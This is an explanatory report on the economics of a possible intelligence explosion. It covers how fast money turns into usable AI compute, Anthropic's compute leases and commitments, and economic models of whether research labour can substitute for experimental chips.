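# Economics of a fast intelligence explosion: capital, compute and the value of commercial deployment

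## What is an intelligence explosion, and where does money enter it?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems that improve AI make progress far faster than recent rates. The statistician I. J. Good outlined the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction, and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. An "explosive development in science" would follow, meaning one "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also guessed, from the number of neurons in the human cortex, that the cost would be high, but thought it "cheap at the price".

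The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That conclusion is too certain, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress can then fade even with no human left in the process. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast Good's argument in investment terms, as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking.

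Current definitions are looser. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) sets no speed threshold because any threshold would be fairly arbitrary.

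Some economists reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, associate it with "infinite intelligence in finite time", and Cunningham and colleagues adopt a similar definition. This infinity is more a property of certain equations than a forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and shows that growth can outrun every exponential without ever reaching infinity. From here on, this report uses the term in its looser sense.

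An intelligence explosion does not require *self-sustaining acceleration*, which is progress that keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human labour and chips, stay fixed. Replacing human researchers with AI could multiply the pace of progress once, and the pace could then stay at the new level. Self-sustaining acceleration also does not guarantee dramatic change soon. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that in an economy that only just meets the condition for it, growth may take many decades to become explosive.

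*Takeoff speed* is how long AI takes to go from roughly matching human AI researchers to far exceeding human experts. Writers choose different start and end points, so their figures usually can't be compared directly. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which the blog Astral Codex Ten explains for lay readers, started from the point when AI could do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and estimated that reaching 100% would take about three years. Davidson then allowed another 1 to 12 months for AI to far surpass human professionals. The forecast's calendar dates are now out of date, but measuring takeoff in years is still useful because the result can be compared with the time it takes to build a data centre.

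### What a developer does with its chips

*Compute* is processing capacity for AI, counted in chips or in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). A developer has several uses for it, including training and experiments. Training is the long computation that produces a new model. Experiments are trial runs that help researchers decide which ideas to use in the next large training run. They are a major use of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

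Running a finished model, whether for customers or inside the company, is called *inference*. When the model writes code and plans experiments for its own developer, inference supplies research labour. Chan and colleagues calculate that once models reach expert level, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands of people.

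*Research compute* is the compute used to run experiments, train new models and run AI researchers. Safety work also needs chips to test models before release, research how to make them behave as intended, and run monitors over other AI systems while they work. Each customer request takes some chip time too.

*Internal deployment* is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can use it. Chan and colleagues observe that the systems that matter for automating research are used inside the company first, so much of the automation could happen out of public view.

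All of these uses compete, because a company cannot use a chip-hour twice or store it for later. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and a chip that is answering customers' questions is not testing a new training method. By contrast, once somebody has found an algorithm, every chip in the company can run it at the same time. There may be some slack, for instance at night, when research jobs can use the chips that customers don't need. But a company that is short of chips has to choose between what it could earn by selling an extra chip-hour and what it could discover by using that hour for research.

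### From money to capability

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) traces AI progress to more compute, usually with more data to match, and to better software, which includes algorithms, training methods, data techniques and the tools engineers build around a model. Money can pay for researchers and data, but it improves models most directly by buying compute. Developers spend capital on chips, buildings and electrical power, which later become working compute. The delay between committing the money and being able to use the compute is the *lead time*. Developers then use the compute for bigger training runs, more experiments and more running copies, which leads to more capable models. For example, GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could write working computer code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

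Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that a jump in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has recently required about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better software. According to figures cited by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. At those rates, a thousandfold gain would take nearly six years from more chips alone, a little over six from better software alone, and about three from both together. This calculation is rough, because a single developer's training compute need not grow at the same rate as the total stock, but it suggests that chips and software have recently contributed about equally. To get the same jump in a few months on the chips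 it already had, a developer would need software to improve many times faster than it has.

### Two loops

The *research loop* is the feedback in which better AI produces better algorithms, which produce better AI. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version, in which AI can already do all of the research. A better algorithm lets the developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. The developer still pays for electricity and staff but does not have to raise money between rounds. The loop can continue without new chips, provided that good ideas do not become scarce too quickly and experiments do not run short of compute.

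In the *commercial loop*, better AI brings in revenue and investment, which buy compute, which produces better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model this loop for the whole economy, with higher output financing further research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to a single AI firm's revenue, where the effect is clearly already at work. Investors can also fund compute before the revenue arrives. Davidson's 2023 model included a "wakeup time" when everyone realises that AI is a big deal and spending jumps. He put it around 2034, but a post on Astral Codex Ten soon raised the possibility that it had already passed. The loop's speed is limited by how fast chips can be made and facilities built. Cunningham and colleagues mainly measure the research side, partly because they expect the larger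 economic loops to be slower.

The two loops also depend on different abilities. The research loop only needs AI to get better at AI research, but customers pay for usefulness across many kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a case in which AI's research ability improves much faster than its broader usefulness. A developer would then have an extraordinary research tool but a fairly ordinary product.

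### Which explosions need new physical capital

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill sort intelligence explosions by what AI has to improve. A *software intelligence explosion* needs no new physical capital, because better algorithms, data and training methods drive progress on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The main built-in delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Refinements after training take much less time.

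The three authors call it an AI-technology explosion when chip designs improve too. Existing factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, but replacing the installed stock takes longer. The authors estimate from the growth of the chip designer Nvidia's sales that printing as many chips as the world already has would take about 12 months. This kind of explosion therefore needs new chips and somewhere to plug them in, but no new factories.

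A full-stack explosion also involves making more chips, with AI and robots building and running the factories and even mining the raw materials. Nearly everything this requires is new physical capital, and a chip factory takes years to build.

One kind of intelligence explosion could follow another. If software progress stalled, better chips might restart it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that software alone would have about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress and the full stack about a 90% chance, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. The full-stack route, which they consider the most likely to keep accelerating, is also the slowest and by far the most expensive.

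### Elasticity

The effect of extra chips on the speed of research can be measured as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Suppose a laboratory with 10,000 research chips finds 200 useful improvements a year, and would find 201 with 100 more chips and the same staff. One percent more chips would give half a percent more improvements, so the elasticity is 0.5. If it stayed at 0.5, doubling the chips would raise the yearly total to only about 283.

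The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as compute. Suppose a laboratory with 10,000 chips gains a million AI researchers but no extra chips for experiments. If labour replaces compute easily, the new researchers can design smaller, better experiments, and the laboratory's findings keep increasing. Otherwise, many of them have to wait for chips, which limits how much they add.

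Economists treat an elasticity of substitution of one as the dividing line. Below one, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the others become, which Aghion and colleagues call a "weak link". Whether AI research falls above or below one is an open question. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure the elasticity between research labour and experimental compute, and they describe it as inconclusive.

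### One year or ten

Suppose, for illustration, that a new data centre takes two years from signed contract to working chips, and that an explosion lasts one year. Money committed on the first day would buy compute that switches on a year after the explosion ends. Revenue earned during the explosion, however large, would also come too late to add new compute before it ends. Chips ordered before the explosion would still arrive, and if the seven-month doubling continued, they would more than triple the total stock during the year. A company could use new money to rent or buy chips that others already had, which might matter enormously to the company but would add nothing to the total.

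If the explosion takes ten years, a company that sells access to its models has time to reinvest the revenue in compute. Compute paid for at the start comes online in year two and earns revenue, which pays for the compute that comes online in year four, and so on. Four such rounds leave at least two years to use the chips. If each round doubled the company's stock, it would end up with sixteen times the chips it began with, most of them bought with customers' money. A rival that had kept its models to itself for research might by then be far behind. In a one-year explosion, the rival could well come out ahead, because the company that sold access would have given up research hours for revenue it had no time to turn into chips.

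## How quickly can money be turned into usable compute?

A developer can turn a small sum of money into working compute within hours, but a very large sum can take five years. Epoch AI estimated these lead times in 2025 by looking at what delays a purchase at each scale. With a few million dollars, a developer can rent chips already running at a cloud company. Spending a few billion usually requires a new data centre, and spending a few hundred billion requires more chips than existing factories can make.

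| Way to get compute | Size of the developer's compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | One to two years |
| Build a very large data centre and a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | Two to three years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | About $30 billion | About two years |
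| Build a new chip factory | About $300 billion | Four to five years |

The dollar figures show how much a developer must be investing in compute before it runs into each obstacle, not the price of the building or the factory.

### From rented chips to new factories

Cloud companies own data centres and rent out chips by the hour, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100. Google Cloud needs between six hours and three days' notice for a reservation. Customers of the big cloud companies can often get hundreds or a few thousand GPUs for weeks or months, which is enough to train a model on roughly the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was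 $3.53. At the lower price, a thousand H100s cost about $2 million a month. Newer chips cost more, with Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

A thousand extra chips would make little difference to a leading developer, which already has the equivalent of more than a million. To get hundreds of thousands quickly, it has to take over chips that somebody else owns or uses. It can outbid a cloud company's other customers as their contracts run out, or it can lease a whole data centre from the owner. Epoch AI's table doesn't include leasing a whole data centre, which can be very fast. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, began leasing a data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs to Anthropic, and the capacity came online over about two months. Building a data centre that large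 normally takes a year or more.

Epoch AI estimates that buying new chips for a finished data centre takes about half a year, based on analysts' reports of waits of "tens of weeks" for H100s and Meta's six-month wait when it added 10,000 chips to a research cluster. The buyer then has to install the chips, which took CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. A developer can prepare by getting the building ready first. In some projects, Anthropic secures data centre space early and delays ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to its share-sale filing (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

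If there is no finished building, the wait is longer. xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, but Epoch AI considers one to two years typical for a site with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Sites drawing more than a gigawatt, enough for perhaps a million GPUs, tend to take longer. The data centre company Crusoe planned to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts two years after starting construction, while Meta's larger Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI chose estimates near the low end because companies build big sites in phases and can use the first buildings while building the rest. Smaller projects can also be slow. TeraWulf, a data centre company, reported in July 2026 that it had leased out about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for Anthropic's use, with delivery spread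 across 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Most of that probably goes on chips. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* puts the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus II, xAI's second Memphis site, at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The benchmark would then be around $11 billion per gigawatt, far below Huang's estimate, so it presumably excludes chips.

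More data centres eventually require more chips than existing factories can supply. Upgrading a factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory takes four to five years. That includes two and a half to three years of construction, based on American chip factories such as the one the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is building in Arizona, plus time for permits and other preparation. Epoch AI expects new factories to become necessary at around $300 billion of compute investment, because such an order could mean tens or hundreds of millions of GPUs. By comparison, TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024.

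### A year for every tenfold increase

Epoch AI used these estimates to derive a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Over the four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time rises from almost nothing to between four and five years. The rule is rough because each estimate rests on only a few cases, and Epoch AI says the true increase could be as small as four months per tenfold increase in compute.

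The delays add up as a developer grows. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030 if its recent growth continued. Accounting for longer lead times moved the date to around 2035.

Part of this slowdown comes from investors' caution. Epoch AI expects them to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase in compute, wait for it to produce a model that customers can use, and check the returns before deciding on the next increase. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. An intelligence explosion might make investors much bolder, but construction would still take time.

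### Why one buyer can get chips when the world can't

The world's stock of AI chips is growing fast, but new money can do little to increase the number delivered over the next twelve months. Factories are already running, upgrades take two years, and other customers have ordered much of the output.

A single developer can still get more compute by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares holdings by converting chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million were in operation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million, based on the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power the company disclosed. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI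 600,000 to 700,000.

Google owned far more, about five million, and Meta about 2.3 million, but both companies also need chips for tasks such as recommending videos and posts, and Google rents many of its chips to cloud customers. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's supply. Smaller AI companies, users of freely downloadable models, and people working on images, biology and robotics probably used much of the rest. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data, and those for Google and Meta are especially uncertain. Even so, a leading developer clearly had millions of chips to bid for.

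Bidding for compute raises its price. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. Higher prices shift chips towards whoever can pay most, and customers who can't afford them have to shrink or delay their work.

The supply of chips owned by other companies would also shrink. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total each year. Epoch AI calculates that they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If an intelligence explosion started then, the two companies would have few outsiders to buy from. They could still bid against each other, but one company's gain would mostly be the other's loss. Even today, if all the leading developers decided in the same month that they were in an explosion, most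 of their money might go into higher prices.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

The transfer between SpaceX and Anthropic is the best documented of this kind, because both companies sold shares to the public in 2026 and had to disclose large contracts. Anthropic published the details in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before such a sale. Other developers also rent compute from outside companies. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon as suppliers, and Meta has signed large deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Even Google, which owns more AI compute than anyone, has reportedly made a deal with SpaceX (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

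Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would take all the capacity at Colossus 1. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed the price in its share-sale filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June while the capacity came online. By June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and part of Colossus II, according to a comparison of the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The full monthly fee works out at about $5.27 per GPU-hour. The sites contain a mixture of chips, so this price is hard to compare with market prices, but it lies between the later hourly prices of an H100 and a B200.

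The companies then enlarged the deal several times. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on terms running into 2029. Payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered the last of the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. So the monthly bill rose about two and a half times within roughly seven months of the first announcement. Cape Fear Advisors gives no GPU count for the October terms, so part of the increase could reflect a higher price per chip.

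SpaceX had reasons to rent chips to a competitor. Its AI division had reported a quarterly operating loss of $2.469 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. It was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, so it could lease out the older site without stopping that work. By the third quarter, computing leases had helped raise SpaceX's AI revenue to $7.6 billion.

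This rented compute is less secure than compute a developer owns. Either company may cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX told the regulator in June that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to somebody else or use it for its own models. In ordinary times SpaceX has little reason to give up such a large customer. But if an intelligence explosion began in 2027 and SpaceX decided its chips were worth more for its own research, it could take them back in about three months, and Anthropic would lose the compute when it was most valuable.

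### What short-term compute costs

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give some idea of what it costs to buy compute quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the results, which the company added to its filing on 2 November. Anthropic had used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". Its revenue was $16.96 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges related to matching its employees' donations.

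Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents a quarter earlier. The filing does not give the premium on short-term compute as a percentage, and these figures are not enough to calculate it exactly. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but Bloomberg has reported that Anthropic is SpaceX's largest customer, which paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the same quarter. Most of the short-term compute may well have come from the SpaceX lease.

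Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open. A company expecting years of steady growth will want to keep the expensive period brief. In a one-year explosion, though, the cheaper capacity might open too late, so a developer with cash would have good reason to pay the premium for short-term compute throughout.

### Orders placed before the explosion

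Most of the new compute that comes online during a short explosion will belong to companies that ordered it beforehand. A company that ordered two years earlier has already been through the slow steps of getting building permits, planning the power connection and reserving chip production. A rival that raises as much money on the first day of the explosion has to begin those steps then, with whatever capacity others haven't reserved.

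These early orders have become very large. By its filing of 10 November, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total overstates what the company could use in a fast explosion, because the payments are spread over about two decades. Half, $451.6 billion, falls due before the end of 2030, and only $70.7 billion, about 8%, in the twelve months after September 2026. Some of that $70.7 billion is for chips Anthropic is already using.

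Some of this compute may never arrive. In the 2 November version of the filing, about $213.8 billion of the commitments either depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or getting regulatory approval, or could be cancelled. Nearly all of that money falls due after September 2027. An intelligence explosion in 2027 would therefore depend mostly on the firmer contracts, while one in 2029 would depend much more on whether suppliers had built what they promised.

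Developers may also order too little compute for an explosion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. This is sensible for a company that has to pay its bills from sales. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, emphasises that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its obligations remain. But a company that plans this way will start an explosion with fewer chips than it would like, and by then it will be too late to order many more.

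Ordering compute early insures a developer against having too little of it. The developer may struggle to use the capacity it paid for if growth is slow, but the order could be worth far more than it cost if an explosion comes. A dollar committed two years before an explosion could therefore be worth more than several dollars raised during it, though nobody has measured the ratio.

### What $50 billion buys in twelve months

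Suppose a developer raises $50 billion in cash on the first day of an intelligence explosion that lasts twelve months. At the October price of $2.74 an hour, the money would rent about 2.1 million H100s for the whole year, or about an eighth of all the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. The developer couldn't rent them all on the first day, however, because nobody has that many idle chips.

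The SpaceX lease offers a more realistic timetable. This timetable assumes that the developer signs a similar deal at once, the chips arrive as quickly as Anthropic's seem to have, and the price stays at June's $5.27 per GPU-hour. Colossus 1's 220,000 or so GPUs have the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. At that ratio, the June deal would provide about 440,000 H100-equivalents, with half of them running by the end of the first month. Rent would then rise to $3.1 billion a month in month eight, as Anthropic's was due to, and stay there.

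These leases would cost about $27 billion over the year, leaving the developer $23 billion to spend on its own chips. At Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, and with about a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt (roughly the ratio for the capacity OpenAI added in 2025), that would buy about 460,000 more H100-equivalents. They would arrive after about six months and then need installing.

For comparison, assume that the developer starts with 6.8 million H100-equivalents. This is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, multiplied by the roughly fourfold growth that Epoch AI expected during 2026.

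| | End of month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased compute, in H100-equivalents | 220,000 | 780,000 | 1.1 million |
| Purchased compute, if a finished data centre is waiting | 0 | 0 | 460,000 |
| Gain over the starting stock | 3% | 11% | 23% |
| Rent paid so far | $0.3 billion | $8.5 billion | $27 billion |

After six months the developer has about a ninth more compute than at the start, and after a year just under a quarter more. If it has no finished data centre, it cannot install the chips it buys, and the gain after a year is only 16%. A data centre begun on the first day might be ready for the last few months if the builders matched xAI's 122 days, but at the usual speed it would open during or after the final month. Money spent on a chip factory would add no compute within the year.

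A smaller developer would benefit much more from the same chips. If it began with a million H100-equivalents, they would more than double its compute. This is probably the strongest argument for raising money during an explosion, because a company with excellent researchers but slightly fewer chips than the leaders could buy more and narrow the gap.

The result also depends heavily on price. If several developers were bidding at once and rents doubled, the leases alone would cost about $53 billion, more than the developer raised. Borrowing would help with purchases. One of CoreWeave's loans covered 70% of the cost of its GPUs, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). On those terms, $23 billion could buy about $77 billion worth of chips, but the developer would still need a supplier to deliver them and data center space with power to run them.

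The world's total compute would grow very little. The leased chips were already in use or on their way to SpaceX, and in a tight market another customer would probably have bought the 460,000 new ones.

### Is money scarcer than chips?

Some people in the industry think finance is the real shortage. The Information published a sponsored article called "Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck", based on a panel with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. All three companies borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out, so they have an interest in persuading lenders that demand is safe. Their account is less one-sided than the title. Lambda's finance chief, Charles Fisher, called the difficulty "more of a choreography problem", because data centres can take years to build while demand appears much sooner.

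The debt markets provide stronger evidence for the view. Worldwide borrowing for AI projects fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Borrowers also paid very different rates. Cape Fear Advisors found a 7% loan secured on a contract with Meta, while Fermi, which is developing an energy and data centre project, paid 12.3% to 16.9% on loans for turbines and other equipment. Anthropic has warned investors that if its suppliers can't get finance, the capacity they promised could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". For instance, $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its site.

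Leading developers are in a different position from these suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It was nevertheless paying a premium for short-term compute, which suggests that it couldn't get enough cheaper compute in time. Another $50 billion would have done little to change that in the same quarter.

Because data centres take time to build, a shortage of finance can later become a shortage of compute. If a data centre can't get a loan in 2026, it won't be open in 2028, when developers may need it for an intelligence explosion. Cash raised during the explosion could repair some of the damage, but mainly at sites that ran out of money close to completion. A developer that paid to finish a nearly complete building, or to equip an empty one, might get compute within a few months. The amount of half-finished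 capacity is hard to predict, but a fall in lending like the one in 2026 would tend to increase it.

### Could advanced AI shorten the wait?

Lead times measured in 2025 are for projects in which people do nearly all of the planning and construction. During an explosion, AI systems could design data centres, negotiate with suppliers, prepare permit applications and schedule building work, and might eventually direct robots on site. Governments might also intervene. Epoch AI mentions a possible "AI Manhattan Project", in which political will and huge upfront spending shorten the timetable. Developers can also save time without any new technology, for example by applying for permits before they have the money to build.

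The construction of Colossus in 122 days is the best evidence that typical lead times contain a lot of slack. If every developer could build that quickly, a data centre begun on the first day of a one-year explosion could run for the last eight months. But Colossus needed more than 100,000 GPUs, which Nvidia was able to supply, and many developers building this quickly at once would compete for the same chips. Faster construction helps most when developers have chips but nowhere to put them. If chips are scarce, the bottleneck is the chip factories, where the equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

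A developer that wants to use new compute before an intelligence explosion ends has to start building at the beginning, when its AI systems are least able to help. By the time they are good enough to reorganise construction or chipmaking, a short explosion may be nearly over. In a takeoff lasting several years, the same abilities would have time to increase the supply of compute, and each improvement could shorten the wait for the next round of chips.

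Epoch AI calls the effects of automation on lead times very speculative and doesn't expect lead times to fall enough to prevent a slowdown in compute growth. That seems right for chip factories over a single year, but it is less certain for data centres, where a fall from two years to four months would be enough to change that conclusion. xAI has already built a data centre in about four months.

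## Can AI research accelerate on a fixed stock of chips?

A developer that raises $50 billion on the first day of a one-year intelligence explosion might end the year with just under a quarter more compute. How much the extra chips help depends on how far the developer can speed up research on the chips it already has.

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion point out that in machine learning you usually have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works. They argue that past some point, more AI researchers won't help without more chips for experiments.

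### A ceiling on research speed

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research it looks like this:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight on compute is α, which is between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ determines how easily labour can replace compute, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). This elasticity is one when ρ is zero and below one when ρ is negative, in which case compute can become a bottleneck.

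If we choose units so that K and L both equal 1 today, Y equals 1 as well. When K stays fixed and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows. With ρ at −1, for example, a thousand times more labour shrinks L^ρ to a thousandth. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and the formula approaches α^(1/ρ) × K. This is a ceiling on research speed, which extra labour can approach but not exceed. With α at 0.5, the ceiling is 32 times today's speed if ρ is −0.2, and only twice today's speed if ρ is −1.

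The table gives research speed as a multiple of today's, with compute fixed and α at 0.5. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling.

| Research labour compared with today | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 |
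| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 2 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, uses this formula to examine the sceptics' argument. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling just under six times today's speed. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

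The ceiling is very sensitive to these numbers. Moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises it from 32 to 1,024. If compute had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the manufacturing estimate would give a ceiling of about 20 instead of 6. Once research reaches its maximum speed, progress slows down if ideas get harder to find.

### What a ceiling does to the value of chips

The ceiling is proportional to K, so near the ceiling, doubling the chips for experiments doubles the speed of research. Further from the ceiling, extra chips speed up research less. For a developer with a thousand times today's research labour, adding 23% more experimental compute (roughly what $50 billion might buy in a year) speeds up research by 11% if ρ is zero, 18% if ρ is −0.2, and 23% if ρ is −1. Extra chips give a larger percentage gain when the bottleneck is tighter. If two developers have equally good AI researchers and both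 are near the ceiling, the one with twice the chips will make progress twice as fast.

But a tighter chip bottleneck also means that research accelerates less. With a thousand times today's labour, doubling the experimental chips raises research speed from about 2 times today's to about 4 times if ρ is −1, and from about 10 times to about 18 times if ρ is −0.2. Money therefore has the most influence over who leads when research accelerates least.

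These examples use all the new chips for experiments. A developer could also use some of them to run more AI researchers. If it doubled both inputs, Y would double whatever the value of ρ. The bottleneck matters because better software can multiply the AI researchers without new chips. If the sceptics are right, better software can't multiply the experiments that matter, so the developer has to buy more chips.

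### What AI companies' spending shows

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for AI developers. In its model, algorithms improve at a rate of θ × A^φ × F^λ. A is the quality of existing algorithms, F is research effort from the production function, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work.

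If σ is above one, growth on a fixed stock of chips can become explosive when φ + λ is greater than one, which earlier studies suggest is possible. If σ is below one, F has a ceiling, so explosive growth requires φ alone to be greater than one. If φ were that high, a constant number of human researchers could already have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. They include wages, staff numbers, GPU rental prices and training compute. A company trying to do its research as cheaply as possible will shift towards whichever input has become relatively cheaper, and σ measures the size of that shift. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by σ percent.

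Whitfill and Wu first used compute itself as the input and estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

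The results differ because the same spending supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs chip-hours or experiments at close to full scale. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and developers spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which suggests that they could easily use it in place of labour. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Developers kept shifting their spending towards these experiments anyway, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them.

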